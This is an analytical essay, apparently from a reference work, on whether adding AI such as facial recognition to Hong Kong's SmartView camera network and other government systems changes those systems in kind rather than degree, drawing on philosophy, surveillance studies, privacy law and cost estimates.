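# When adding AI to existing infrastructure changes its character and not only its degree

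## The argument that adding AI to old systems changes little

Governments ran cameras, population registers and benefits offices long before they had AI. Infrastructure here means a lasting system of equipment, records or staff that many activities rely on. Officials who add AI to infrastructure often argue that the existing rules suffice because the practice is old, the public has accepted it, and the software only makes it faster or cheaper. This incremental argument can be right. For example, a benefits office that replaces its filing cabinets with a database may treat every claimant exactly as before. But the argument can fail if the software changes what the authority can do to people, because rules written for the old system may not cover the new one. A network of street cameras in Hong Kong is an example of the argument in use.

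### Hong Kong's SmartView network

On 16 November 2026 the Hong Kong police switched on facial recognition in SmartView, their network of cameras in public places, as CNA reported in *Hong Kong rolls out AI facial recognition across CCTV network* (2026). The network dates from 2024. Early that year Raymond Siu, then the police commissioner, announced 2,000 cameras, starting with 615 in March at crime hotspots that draw large crowds. Siu would not rule out facial recognition, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. In July 2024, when the police had only 15 sets of cameras on trial in the district of Mong Kok, Chris Tang, the security secretary, said the cameras would get facial recognition and called this "a natural trend", as Ma (2024) reported in *Minister*.

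The police then began to link cameras that other bodies had installed. By July 2025 they were in talks with the transport, housing and leisure departments and the railway operator, MTR. In RTHK's *Police eye year-end facial recognition use in CCTVs* (2025), Senior Superintendent Eric Leung said that many of the new police cameras already had facial recognition functions, and that the force could activate them "when our backend is ready", meaning the central computers that process the pictures. That October, Tang told lawmakers that AI, already in use to monitor crowds and read licence plates, "will naturally be applied to people", according to an agency story in the Jamaica Observer (2025). Four private shopping malls had agreed to connect their cameras by mid-November 2026, according to *逾萬支鏡頭升級 銳眼明天起能認人* (2026) in the newspaper Wen Wei Po (香港文匯報).

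Press reports differ on the size of the network. Noovo Info's *Hong Kong active la reconnaissance faciale par IA* (2026), an Agence France-Presse story, gives more than 5,000 cameras, while Zhao's *Hong Kong's AI-powered surveillance camera network also safeguards national security* (2026) gives more than 10,000. RTHK's *Police hope to adopt CCTV facial recognition this year* (2026) reports that about 11,000 cameras were in use at the end of 2025, of which the police had installed 5,000 and other government departments 6,000. The smaller figure therefore probably covers only the police's own cameras, and the larger one all connected cameras.

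The same caution applies to the plan for 60,000 cameras by 2028. The government's target of 20,000 more each year includes other departments' cameras as well as new ones, according to Information for Practice's *Hong Kong police may add facial recognition to CCTV cameras this year*, a reprint of a Hong Kong Free Press story. In 2024 Tang spoke of installing 2,000 to 2,500 a year. At that rate the police would own about 12,500 cameras at the end of 2028, roughly a fifth of the total. The rate may well have risen since, but most of the growth seems likely to come from cameras that others installed for another purpose.

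Joe Chow, the present commissioner, said just before the launch that the new functions would strengthen the existing surveillance systems. But the police had built those systems partly with facial recognition in mind. Siu and Tang had both raised it before most of the cameras went up, and the police went on to buy many cameras with the function built in. Nobody hid this, and newspapers reported it. Still, a resident who accepted the first cameras as ordinary CCTV was accepting the early part of a larger plan, and officials could later present that part as settled practice to which they were only adding.

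Police can use facial recognition in two ways, according to the anoni.net community's *Facial recognition and mall cameras in Hong Kong's SmartView programme* (2026), which draws on local press reports. In a retrospective search, officers enter a suspect's features and the system looks for that face in stored footage from chosen cameras or times. In live use, the system raises an alert as soon as a person police are looking for appears on camera, such as an elderly person whose family has supplied a photograph. The police say they lack the computing power to run recognition on every camera at once, so they direct it to particular cameras as needed. That limit may not last, since *警「銳眼計劃」閉路電視本月加入人臉識別功能* (陳, 2026) reports that all 60,000 cameras should be able to use the function by 2028.

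The police set out their defence in a statement to Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, two days after the launch. According to Zhao's report, they said the AI features are only investigative tools that help officers sift footage. Officers review whatever the system flags and use other methods of investigation before they act, as under existing procedures. Only a small number of trained officers have access, and they need a supervisor's approval for each use. The force logs every operation and reviews it for compliance. The police keep footage for at most 31 days and facial recognition data for at most 180.

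Critics had objected well before the launch. OECD's *Hong Kong Plans Mass CCTV and Facial Recognition Rollout* (2024), an entry in a database of AI incidents, records warnings of mass surveillance, privacy violations and political repression. The political setting makes these warnings somewhat more plausible. Biometric Update's *Hong Kong to increase the number of facial recognition cameras* reports that more than 10,000 people were arrested over the 2019 pro-democracy protests, and the police's own information page, Hong Kong Police Force's *SmartView*, lists "Safeguarding National Security" first among the scheme's purposes. Critics can support using the cameras to find a robber or a lost pensioner and still question who else the police may look for.

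The safeguards do not fully resolve that question, because nearly all of them operate inside the force. A police officer approves the search, and the police keep and review the log. The force did commission a consultancy to assess the effect on privacy, and says it consults the Privacy Commissioner, the city's data protection regulator. The anoni.net community quotes an officer as telling local television that the commissioner saw "absolutely no problem" with connecting the malls. In their own general guidance of October 2025, the commissioner was more cautious, advising that people do not normally expect cameras to identify and track them by face, so such use needs strong justification.

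The police also report that by 31 October 2026 SmartView had helped to solve 2,192 criminal cases and arrest 2,831 people. They give no estimate of how many cases officers would have solved anyway. The figures are evidence for the cameras, but because they end before facial recognition went live, they are of very little use in judging what it added. So far, the evidence for facial recognition itself comes from a trial, in which police found a missing person in their eighties within an hour and a half of the report and, as 陳 notes, also arrested suspects.

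### Collecting information and analysing it

Much of the dispute depends on the distinction between collecting information and analysing it. Collecting means obtaining and keeping information, as when a camera records a street or a clerk files a form. Analysing means working something out from that information, for instance that the same woman appears in two frames, or that two forms give different addresses for the same man.

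An authority can record a great deal of video but watch hardly any of it. If 11,000 cameras run around the clock, they record 264,000 hours of footage a day. Watching all of it once, with one viewer per screen working eight-hour shifts, would take 33,000 people. No police force does this. Officers look at the small part that bears on a case, and the system deletes the rest after a month. Coverage, the share of footage that a person or machine examines, must therefore be very low in an ordinary camera network.

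周 (2026), in *香港要把商场摄像头接进警方系统，下一步是人脸识别*, a commentary for the Chinese news site Guancha, applies the distinction to SmartView. Traditional CCTV is closer to a way of recording evidence. After a crime, police look for nearby cameras, ask for the recordings and search them for a suspect. With live links and facial recognition, the same cameras could become a way of finding people, and police could learn where a wanted person is now as well as where that person was yesterday. Writing a month before the launch, 周 added that Hong Kong did not yet have a complete system of this sort.

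Analysis can also produce new records. Even after the footage is gone, police can use the 180 days of facial recognition data to establish when, where and on which camera a person they searched for appeared. The police say they keep this data longer because it takes up little space and some crimes are investigated half a year or more after the event. According to *香港銳眼計劃的臉部辨識與商場鏡頭接入* (2026), the Chinese edition of the anoni.net article, press reports up to 8 November did not make clear whether the data covers only the people police search for or everyone who passes a camera. If it covers everyone, the software is adding to the data collected as well as analysing it.

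AI can now do more with video than match faces. Facial recognition software finds a face in an image, converts it into a list of numbers and compares that list with the one for another face. It reports a match if the two are close enough, based on a threshold the operator sets. A loose threshold gives more false matches, a strict one misses more of the people sought, and bad light or a turned head makes both problems worse. Other software reads licence plates, estimates crowd size or follows one person from camera to camera by clothing and build. Newer models that handle both images and language can take a question in ordinary words, such as when a white van stopped outside a certain door, and return the moments that seem to fit.

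Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can go through hundreds of pages, extract names, dates and sums of money, translate, summarise, and find contradictions between documents. Older software mostly needed information in tidy columns, but these models can work with the letters, scanned reports and phone call transcripts that make up most of a case file. A model can also work as an agent, carrying out a chain of steps without a person prompting each one. Given access to an office's systems, it can open a file, check a claim against other records, apply the office's rules and draft a decision with reasons. It still makes mistakes, such as overlooking an exception or inventing a detail, and a fluent draft can make them harder to spot. But an office that used to check a sample of its files can now consider checking all of them.

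### The incremental argument in five premises

Officials can make the case for SmartView, with small changes, for almost any AI that they add to an old system. Set out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. The authority collects nothing new.
2. A person could already do by hand what the software does.
3. An official still decides.
4. The authority claims no new legal power.
5. Each step is small beside what already exists.

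The argument is that AI changes an accepted practice only in degree, meaning its scale or speed, so the existing rules are enough.

This is a reconstruction, and no single official need hold all of it. The premises also don't establish the last part of the conclusion, that existing rules suffice. The rules suffice only if they were what kept the old practice within acceptable bounds, and none of the five premises shows that they were. Even so, each premise has appeal.

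Premise 1, that the authority collects nothing new, fits how people usually think about surveillance, because the camera is the part they can see. As 周 observes, discussion of Hong Kong's network used to centre on how many cameras the police were installing. The same camera filmed someone who crossed a street in Mong Kok on 15 November and again on 17 November. If the filming was acceptable on the first day, it is not obvious what more the police collected from that person on the second.

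Premise 2, that a person could do the same work by hand, is most appealing in Tang's own example. After a robbery, officers check footage camera by camera and may trace the culprit a few hours later. With AI, Tang said in 2024, they could do it "instantly". Nobody thinks those hours of watching protected anyone's rights. If an officer may lawfully look at each picture, a rule against looking at them quickly seems only to waste time, and the delay also harms people, such as a missing pensioner who is still wandering the streets.

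Many people who fear AI in government worry that nobody can argue with a machine. Premise 3, that an official still decides, addresses that fear. An officer of at least inspector's rank must approve a SmartView search, and can refuse. Another officer looks at the match and may see that it is the wrong man. If things still go wrong, there is a person a court can question. On this view, a match is like an informant's tip, which is useful but sometimes mistaken, and is not grounds for an arrest until somebody has checked it.

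Premise 4, that the authority claims no new legal power, will carry most weight with lawyers. Legislatures usually debate police powers when the police ask for a new one, and the force says it has not asked. The legal tests for stopping or arresting someone have not changed. Tang said in 2024 that the installation of the cameras was "in full compliance with our privacy law", and the police say the same of the link to the malls. If the law already lets officers film a street and study the film, one can fairly argue that the public settled the matter when it accepted that law, and that a new debate over every new tool would leave the police with methods as old as the statute.

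Premise 5, that each step is small, describes a sensible way to run a public authority, which can test each step and stop if it goes wrong. Hong Kong's police started with 15 sets of cameras, and they tried out facial recognition in October before launching it in November. Small steps are also easy to defend by comparison, because some other place has nearly always gone further. Tang cited 7.3 million cameras in the United Kingdom and Singapore's plan for 200,000 by 2030. Officials can also make comparisons with the past. By February 2026 Hong Kong had 11,000 cameras, and Chow said that month that society had "broadly opposed" cameras when the police looked into them 20 or 30 years earlier, but that "times have changed."

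## When a difference of degree becomes a difference in kind

Officials who say that facial recognition only speeds up police work mean that the work is still of the same kind, while their critics think it has become a different kind. Neither side usually states what would count as a change of kind, and much of the appeal of premise 5, that each step is small compared with what already exists, comes from this omission. Philosophers have definitions that help, although they developed them for other purposes.

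### Adler's distinctions

The American philosopher Mortimer Adler distinguished differences in degree from differences in kind in *The Difference of Man and the Difference It Makes* (1967), a book about which of the two separates human beings from other animals. He restated the distinction about twenty years later in a chapter that a philosophy newsletter has reprinted as *Intellect* (2020). By Adler's definition, two things differ in degree when both have some property and one has more of it, as one runway is longer than another. They differ in kind when one has at least one property that the other lacks, as a triangle has angles and a circle has none. Finding more such properties makes it more certain that the two things differ in kind, but does not increase the difference. Things can also differ in both ways at once, so a long list of similarities between an old system and a new one does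 not prove that they are the same in kind.

Adler called a difference in kind superficial if an underlying difference in degree explains it. *Identity and "The Difference"*, Judith Economos's 1968 conference paper on Adler's book, puts this idea into symbols, which are simplified here. Suppose two things have amounts a and b of some graded property, and a critical amount t lies between them (a < t < b). If being on opposite sides of t fully explains why the second thing has a further property Q and the first lacks it, the two differ superficially in kind.

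Adler's example was water. A pond cooled from 15°C to 5°C stays liquid, but one cooled from 1°C to −1°C eventually freezes, and a person can then walk across it. The molecules are the same throughout, and only their motion changes, by degrees. The size of a change is therefore a poor guide to whether it produces a difference in kind. "Superficial" here describes how the difference arises, and a superficial difference can still be important.

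A radical difference in kind is one that no underlying difference in degree explains. Adler believed the human intellect was an example, but he would not offer one from physics or the rest of living nature because he expected somebody to find an underlying difference in degree. The case against the incremental argument does not depend on radical differences. Even if an official is right that software has changed only the speed and cost of police work, the system could still have become different in kind on Adler's definitions, in the way that ice differs from water.

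According to Economos, Adler also recognised merely apparent differences in kind, where two things differ greatly in degree and nobody has intermediate examples to hand. Someone who saw a town's records in a card cabinet in 1950 and next saw them in a database in 2010 might take these for two kinds of thing only because they had not seen the stages in between. Critics who claim a difference in kind therefore need to identify a property that one has and the other lacks, not just a striking contrast between before and after.

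Two of Economos's doubts about the whole scheme matter here. First, differences in kind are too easy to find. On Adler's definition, a man with two arms differs in kind from a man with one, and any two objects differ in kind because they are in different places. The definition therefore needs a limit on which properties count. Second, a thing's kind may depend on the model used to describe it. A gas has a temperature and a single molecule has none, but that is partly because physicists define temperature only for large collections of molecules. Likewise, a street camera can be truthfully described as a device for recording light or as a means for police to find people. Facial recognition leaves the camera's kind unchanged under the first description but may well change it under the second.

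Whether adding AI makes a difference of degree or of kind depends on the purpose of the comparison. The argument that the change is only incremental ends with the claim that existing rules are enough, so the properties that matter are the ones those rules depended on.

### Small steps and the heap

Premise 5 resembles an old puzzle called the sorites, from the Greek word for a heap. One grain of sand is not a heap, and adding one grain never turns something that is not a heap into one. It follows that a million grains are not a heap, which is absurd. The same reasoning applies to cameras. The 15 sets of cameras that Hong Kong's police tried out in Mong Kok could not follow a person across the city. Adding one camera never gives a network that ability, so a network of 60,000 cannot do it either.

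The logic of this argument is sound, because if every new system were the same in kind as the one before it, the last would be the same in kind as the first. But officials can usually show only that each step is small, or that nobody can point to a difference it made. Those facts can hold for every pair of neighbouring systems without holding for the first and the last. On a paint card, each shade may look identical to its neighbour while one end of the card is white and the other grey. If "no single step changed the kind" means only that no single step made a noticeable difference, it does not follow that the whole series left the kind unchanged.

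With water, the step that breaks the chain is easy to find because it crosses the freezing point. With a heap, nobody can find that step, and philosophers disagree about why. Some hold that a heap begins at an exact number of grains, but that people cannot know the number. Others hold that "one more grain makes no difference" is very slightly less than true each time, and that the shortfalls add up. Still others hold that "heap" has many acceptable precise meanings, each with its boundary at a different grain. All three groups deny that the claim about one more grain is wholly true at every step, and the argument fails without that claim.

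Small steps also grow in absolute size, because officials measure each against the last. Suppose a police unit can run 100 searches a day and increases its capacity by 20% ten times. It ends with 100 × 1.2¹⁰, or about 619 searches a day, 6.2 times its original capacity. The tenth step, from 516 to 619, adds more searches than the unit could run at the start, but it is still only a 20% increase. Hong Kong's planned growth from about 11,000 cameras at the end of 2025 to 60,000 by 2028 equals between nine and ten such steps.

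An increase in scale becomes a difference in kind only when it crosses a threshold, so 619 searches a day may be just like the first 100. If a benefits office can check 10% of its files and its capacity grows by 20% at a time, it can check 89% after twelve increases and all of them after thirteen. The thirteenth increase removes any chance that a claimant will escape a check. In practice, the threshold is often the point at which an authority can afford to examine everything it holds.

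The effect of a step also depends on the steps before it. Police who add face searches to 15 cameras in one district may learn that a man crossed the road there, but if they add the same software to 11,000 cameras, they may learn where he went all week. An official who judges only the software will consider it equally modest in both cases.

A vague boundary still has clear cases on each side. Nobody can say on which day a child becomes an adult, but there is no doubt about a child of four or a woman of forty. Defenders of premise 5 can correctly reply that without a sharp line any cut-off is arbitrary, and that a regulator who objects to the 5,000th camera cannot say what was wrong with it that was not wrong with the 4,999th. That is a fair complaint against anybody who claims to know exactly where the line falls. Legislatures choose an age such as 18 because courts need one, and although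 the choice of 18 over 17 or 19 is partly arbitrary, the decision to put a line somewhere between four and forty is not. A limit on how long police may keep footage is arbitrary in the same harmless way.

A harder problem is that the norms used to judge a change also shift. *Privacy Nicks* (2024), an article on American privacy law, argues that the law uses social norms to decide what counts as a violation, although people can get used to being observed. By ignoring encroachments that are too small to matter one at a time, such as another doorbell camera, the law helps people get used to them, which weakens the norm that would have condemned the next one. The argument casts some doubt on the Hong Kong police commissioner's remark that times have changed since society opposed cameras. Acceptance alone does not show whether people changed their minds because cameras caught robbers, which would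 be a good reason, or stopped noticing the cameras.

The prediction that small steps will lead to large ones is a separate claim, known as a slippery slope argument. The sorites is only one kind. Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman, in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, cite a classification by the philosopher Douglas Walton that also includes slopes of precedent, slopes of cause and effect, and a combination of all three. They describe a slope as a series of arguments in which accepting one makes the next more likely but not inevitable. *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, by the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, describes the practical difficulty. A voter may think a modest measure is a fairly good idea but fear that it will help others pass a larger one that the voter strongly opposes. The voter can either give up the benefits of the modest measure or accept it and trust that the larger one will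 not follow.

Trust is easier to justify if someone has written down where the steps should stop. Verfassungsblog's *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (2022) quotes a committee on terrorism that thought it "hardly thinkable" to extend surveillance on the vague grounds of a terrorism act to serious crime in general. Such a statement cannot bind a later parliament, but it gives critics a fixed point for comparison. Premise 5 is strongest where an authority can test each step and stop. To do that, the authority has to compare the present system with the first one as well as with last year's.

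### Four questions about a system's character

Such a comparison needs a list of things to compare. The rules for a camera network or a benefits office rest on assumptions about whom the staff deal with, what they can find out, who has to agree and what would stop them from going too far. The character of the system can therefore be put as four questions:

1. Who is affected? The answer changes if an authority that dealt with particular people, such as suspects or applicants, now examines everyone who walks past or appears in a file.
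2. What can be asked? The answer changes if staff can in practice answer a sort of question that used to defeat them. One example is a search without a named suspect, which starts from a place, time or trait and returns people.
3. Whose cooperation is needed? The answer changes if the authority no longer depends on people who could have refused, delayed or complained, such as clerks, officers or another department.
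4. Which restraints still work? Some restraints are written rules. Others are practical limits, which come from cost, effort or the need for willing staff. The answer changes if something that used to stop the authority no longer does.

The test is this reference's own synthesis, and no scholar discussed here proposes the four questions as a set. As with Adler's properties, one changed answer is enough to make a change one in kind, and more give greater assurance. If all four answers stay the same, the change is one of degree. For example, adding a second camera to a street that already has one is a change of degree, because it only films a few more pedestrians.

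The sociologist Gary Marx has a much longer list. His 2002 essay "What's New About the 'New Surveillance'?" compared older and newer ways of watching people on 27 dimensions, according to Marx and Muschert (2007) in *Personal Information, Borders, and the New Surveillance Studies*. In *Surveillance Studies* (2015), Marx defines the new surveillance as scrutiny that uses technical means "to extract or create information" about individuals, groups and contexts. By contexts he means settings and patterns of relationships, rather than a person the watcher has already identified. He adds that sources which reveal little separately may reveal a good deal when combined.

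Much of this fits the four questions. *Marx, Gary T* (2018), in The SAGE Encyclopedia of Surveillance, Security, and Privacy, describes traditional surveillance as close observation of a suspect, whereas the new surveillance covers whole categories, as when airport staff search every traveller. This changes who is affected. Marx's interest in contexts and combined data relates to what can be asked. He also notes that people often comply with the new surveillance involuntarily and without knowing it, which relates to whose cooperation is needed. *Genies*, another of his essays, covers restraints, listing distance, darkness, time and scattered data among the things that keep information out of reach.

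But most of Marx's dimensions are scales. Surveillance can become cheaper, more remote and more continuous with no point at which it becomes a different thing, so the list is better for describing a system than for deciding whether it has changed in kind. The list also includes how visible the surveillance is, which the four questions cover less well. Secrecy counts in the test only indirectly, because people cannot avoid or complain about what they do not notice. Someone who thinks it is wrong in itself to watch people without their knowledge could reasonably add a fifth question about secrecy.

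James Rule, another American sociologist, proposed measures of surveillance capacity in *Private Lives and Public Surveillance* (1973). David Lyon writes in *The Electronic Eye* that Rule started from an imagined "total surveillance society" and argued that only limits on capacity keep real societies from becoming one. Marx and Muschert mention three of Rule's measures: the size of a system's files, how centralised it is, and how quickly different systems communicate. All three vary by degree, and an auditor could measure them every year, so they are useful for tracking a long series of small steps.

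Rule's measures can still miss a threshold. If an office links two registers of a million people each, the files grow no larger, but an official can now find out who appears in both. Lyon says the very rapid growth of surveillance raises the question of a qualitative shift, and he argues that there is a new surveillance. But he does not assume that it must bring tighter social control, and he points out that computer networks decentralize operations as well as centralize them. A system could therefore score higher on one of Rule's measures and lower on another.

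The account nearest to the four-question test comes from Bert-Jaap Koops, a Dutch scholar of regulation and technology. Function creep commonly means the gradual spread of a system to uses beyond its original one. Koops observes that writers had rarely defined the term or explained why the spread should worry anyone. In *The concept of function creep* (2021) he defines it as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in what a data-processing system properly does. He distinguishes it from ordinary innovation in his abstract for Tilburg University's *TILT seminar*. Function creep appears linear but involves a qualitative change that people have not sufficiently acknowledged as one, and so have not discussed.

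An essay published by the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, objects that Koops and others treat function creep as an exception. It argues that the ability to take on new functions is a core feature of algorithmic systems, and that creep is how they normally work. The Hong Kong case gives this objection some support, since officials there spoke of facial recognition early on and the change was noticeable. Koops could answer that people may still not discuss an announced change as a change in kind. Hong Kong's security secretary used the phrase "a natural trend", which does not invite much discussion.

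Function is also narrower than character. A network that police built to solve crimes and still use for that purpose has arguably kept its function, but the four answers may have changed.

### Trying the test on ordinary machines

The test is useful only if it can tell cases apart, including cases with no AI in them. Suppose a benefits office buys better typewriters, so that a clerk who typed 40 words a minute now types 60. The clerk still writes to the same claimants about the same matters, needs the same signature, and has to follow the same rules. All four answers stay the same, so the change is one of degree, even though the 50% increase is much larger than any of the 20% steps above.

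A sharper camera lens is normally another change of degree, but it can cross a threshold. Suppose a camera takes a picture 1,920 pixels wide of a square 20 metres across. A face 15 centimetres wide then covers about 14 pixels, which is very few for recognising a stranger. A better lens and sensor that double the picture's width to 3,840 pixels raise that to about 29. At some point as the number rises, police who could find out only what happened in the square can also find out who was there. This is a difference in kind only if no other camera nearby already showed faces clearly. Even then, it is a superficial difference in Adler's sense, because it depends on the number of pixels.

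Adding a searchable index to a paper archive counts as a change in kind, even if the index consists of cards in a drawer. An archive might shelve 50,000 pages of local court records by date and let anyone read them. At a minute per page, a reader would need 833 hours, or about 21 working weeks, to find every case that involved a certain woman. With an index of names, the search would take a few minutes. The index adds no facts to the archive, but it removes the woman's practical obscurity, which is what lawyers call the protection people have when information about them is open to all but too laborious to find.

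Premise 2 is true in principle, because a person could always have answered the question by hand. But hardly anybody will spend 21 weeks on a neighbour's past, and that may be partly why a rule that opened the archive to everyone was acceptable.

The speed camera is a harder case. Suppose a town replaces a police patrol on one road with a camera that photographs speeding cars and keeps no record of other cars. The same speed limit still applies to every driver, and the test is still whether a car was going too fast. On that view, the town is only enforcing the law more thoroughly. But the patrol was there for only a few hours a week, and the officer could let off a driver who was rushing to hospital. The camera works all night, and no officer at the roadside has to decide that a fine is worthwhile. If the officer's discretion was a restraint on the law, the answers about cooperation and restraints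 have changed. If it was a defect, because officers stopped some sorts of driver more readily than others, the town has lost nothing worth keeping.

People who agree on every fact about that road can still disagree about this. The test shows where they disagree but does not settle the question. A different camera, which stores the number plate and time of every passing car, raises no such doubt, because police can then look up where a law-abiding driver was last Tuesday.

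### The objection that "kind" is only a label

A sceptic may say that whether people call a change one of kind or of degree depends on whether they dislike it. This suspicion has some basis. Koops himself calls "function creep" a pejorative, and thinks its purpose in a debate is to let people expose a change and demand discussion of it. Economos's point about models also supports the sceptic, because anyone can pick a description that makes a change they dislike look like a new kind of thing.

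However, the test's results need not follow people's preferences, as they would if the objection were right. The index to the court archive is a change in kind that many would welcome, including historians and people looking for lost relatives. A police force that doubles its foot patrols in one poor district, under the same rules and with the same powers, has made a change of degree on all four questions, though the residents may detest it and may be right to. Most of the answers are also matters of fact that people on opposing sides can check together, such as whether staff can start a search from a photograph without a name, or whether anybody outside the police has to approve the search.

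The sceptic is right that the choice of these four questions reflects a concern with the power authorities have over people. An engineer interested in accuracy or an accountant interested in cost would choose others. Marx says that surveillance is neither good nor bad in itself and that context and conduct make it so, and the same is true of a change in kind. It is only a reason to review the rules written for the older system, and those who review them may decide to keep them all.

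## How cheap analysis removes an unwritten limit on power

Premise 2 of the incremental argument, that a person could already do by hand what the software does, is true of nearly any single task but much weaker for the whole job. Watching everything that Hong Kong's cameras recorded at the end of 2025 would have taken 33,000 people, and no government was going to hire that many. If that expense was part of what made the cameras acceptable, software that removes it speeds up the work and also removes a reason for accepting the cameras.

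### Costs that do the work of rules

In *Structural Rights in Privacy*, the American legal scholar Harry Surden (2007) argues that prices, social norms and physical obstacles protect privacy alongside law, because each makes some conduct harder or more expensive. Surden calls the physical obstacles structural constraints. Some are deliberate, like a fence. Others are latent, meaning nobody designed them and they exist only because technology cannot yet do something cheaply. For example, people expect the contents of a closed bag to stay private, and that expectation needs no legal protection as long as onlookers cannot see inside from a distance. Most of the practical limits described in the previous section are latent constraints.

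Surden then extends a definition by the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld, who held that a person has a legal right against an intrusion when other people have a duty to refrain from it. Surden reasons that if the effort or expense of intruding makes people refrain as reliably as a duty would, the person has something that works like a right, although no legislature granted it.

This protection can disappear without anybody deciding to remove it. Surden's example is court files that contain social security numbers and financial details. Paper files were as laborious to search as the archive in the previous section, so legislators had little reason to forbid such searches. When courts put searchable documents online, no rule prohibited searching them. Surden compares this to the repeal of a privacy law, except that people would have noticed a repeal.

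Legislators may have left a search legal because they assumed that nobody would carry it out on a large scale. Officials who rely on premise 2 can truthfully say that the law never prohibited a search that software has now made cheap, but this does not show that legislators considered the search and found it harmless.

A new law may not fully restore the protection that the high cost of analysis provided. Surden contrasts a speed limit, which drivers can break at the risk of a fine, with a car whose computer prevents it from exceeding 100 miles per hour. Similarly, a police force without enough staff cannot read every file, but one that lacks only permission can read them all and hope that nobody finds out.

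### Practical obscurity

In 1989 the U.S. Supreme Court decided whether people keep any privacy in facts already on public record. Journalists had used the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public access to many federal records, to ask the FBI for Charles Medico's rap sheet, a summary of his criminal history. Medico was an officer of a company with defence contracts and allegedly had improper dealings with a corrupt congressman. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which lost the case, the requesters sued in 1979, and the FBI released its files on Medico's brothers after they died but still refused to release his.

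The journalists argued that since the events in a rap sheet were already public, Medico's interest in keeping the summary private was close to zero. This is very close to premise 2, because a determined reporter could have compiled the same list by visiting the courthouses and police stations. The Court disagreed, seeing "a vast difference" between records that somebody might find by searching the whole country and a computerised summary in one place. The justices pointed out that if the summary were freely available, nobody would need the Act to get it, and the government would not have spent money compiling it. The Court took the phrase "practical obscurity" from the government's argument.

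The decision gives narrow support to the idea that compiling records can change what they reveal. The justices were interpreting one exemption in a statute, and they noted that the constitutional question was separate. Medico's obscurity also protected him only from reporters, neighbours and employers. The FBI had already compiled rap sheets on 24 million people and could share them with other police forces, banks and licensing officials.

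### What it costs to follow somebody

Cost is one practical limit on surveillance. In *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, Bankston and Soltani (2014) estimated what US federal agents would spend to track one suspect's movements, using the facts of a court case in which police had tracked a car by GPS for 28 days.

An agent's salary, benefits and extra pay for long hours come to about $130,962 a year, or $50 for each of 2,600 working hours. A single agent on foot may lose the suspect or attract attention, so covert pursuit takes about five agents. Five cars with one agent in each cost $275 an hour, including $5 to run each car. With a radio beeper in the suspect's car, two agents in one car can follow the suspect. With a GPS device, nobody has to. Two agents spend an hour installing it and another hour removing it, which costs $200, and the network charges $40 a month.

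| Method | Agents on duty throughout | Cost per hour over 1 day | Cost per hour over 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five cars | 5 | $275.00 | $275.00 |
| Five agents on foot | 5 | $250.00 | $250.00 |
| One car with a radio beeper | 2 | $113.33 | $105.30 |
| One car with a device that imitates a phone mast | 2 | $105.00 | $105.00 |
| GPS device on the car | 0 | $10.00 | $0.36 |
| Phone location from the network operator | 0 | $1.25 to $5.21 | $0.04 to $4.17 |

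Over 28 days, the five cars would cost $184,800, 770 times as much as the GPS device at $240. The beeper would cost only about 60% less than the cars, mainly because it still needs people on duty for the whole four weeks.

Bankston and Soltani counted only the cost of obtaining the locations, not the cost of equipment or of reviewing and using the information. Their figures therefore show how cheap collection had become by 2014, not how cheap analysis was. Leaving out analysis hardly matters for one suspect, since a detective can read through a month of one car's journeys fairly quickly. It matters a great deal when there are a million cars to analyze, and AI makes that work cheaper.

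### How many people the Stasi needed

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, tried to watch the country's whole population when people had to do nearly all the analysis. In October 1989 it had about 91,000 full-time staff, according to *Staatssicherheit. Ein Lesebuch zur DDR-Geheimpolizei*, a reader published by Germany's federal archive. That was one for every 180 inhabitants, while the Soviet KGB had one for nearly 600. At the Stasi's ratio, Hong Kong, with about 7.5 million people, would need some 42,000 staff.

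The Stasi also had informants, though historians' counts differ. Bruce's *Participatory Repression?* (2014) gives 173,000 and reports that about one in 50 East Germans aged 18 to 80 worked for the Stasi in some way. A study by the historian Helmut Müller-Enbergs raised the number to around 189,000, according to DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008), and the BStU, the archive that held the Stasi's files, gives the same figure.

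These totals overstate how many people were watching. Bruce found that in the district of Perleberg, only 24 of the 53 full-time staff worked directly on surveillance, and most of the others were clerks or guards. Nationally, nearly two fifths of the informants either lent their homes for secret meetings or reported only in general terms.

In the late 1980s the Stasi could have tapped at most 4,000 calls at once, in a country of 16 million, and it had far too few people to evaluate what it heard, according to Arno Polzin's chapter on letters and telephones for the Bundesarchiv. Its Leipzig office had machines that could open and reseal up to 1,000 letters a shift, but it lacked the staff to run them and read the contents. An internal Stasi thesis gives a figure of about 800 letters a day for a single reader, which Polzin finds hard to believe as a regular workload. These limits make it hard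 to accept the BStU's statement that the staff and informants made "total surveillance" of East German society possible.

The Stasi expanded fastest between 1968 and 1982, after which the state's financial crisis allowed only small increases. Even a government that devoted an extraordinary share of its workforce to surveillance could not afford to examine everything it could intercept.

### The price at which an authority can examine everyone

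A simple formula shows how cost limits the number of people an authority can examine. It is this reference's own illustration, and it leaves out a good deal:

coverage = min(1, B / (c × N))

An authority has a budget B for examining N items, such as files, people or cameras, and examining one item costs c. The budget pays for B/c examinations, so the authority can examine a share B/(cN) of the items. This share, called coverage, cannot exceed 1, because at 1 the authority has examined everything.

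Suppose a benefits office has a million files and $1 million a year to check them. If a check costs $20, the office can examine 5% of its files. At $2 it can examine half, and at $1 all of them. Below $1, coverage stays at 100% and the office has money left over.

While coverage is below 1, the office has to choose which files to open, and it will usually choose those that already look suspicious because of a tip or an odd figure. When coverage reaches 1, it can open every file first and then decide which claimants look suspicious. The cost per file may fall smoothly, but the need to choose ends at a specific price, B/N, which is $1 in this example. In Adler's terms, the change is a superficial difference in kind, because a difference in degree explains it.

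Even at low coverage, an office can look without suspicion by picking files at random, as police sometimes do with breath tests. N can also grow. Hong Kong's planned increase from 11,000 cameras to 60,000 multiplies N by about 5.5, so unless the budget rises, the cost per camera must fall by the same factor to keep coverage the same. An authority that can afford to examine everybody may still decide not to, but it then needs a reason or a rule, whereas before it had no choice.

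A government can make heavy use of a collection of records that it could never read through. Banks and other firms send FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes unit, roughly 4 million reports of suspicious activity a year, and the unit reads almost none of them, according to McKenzie in *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely*. Agents of the immigration service, ICE, still run about a million searches on the database of these reports each year, presumably for people they already have in mind.

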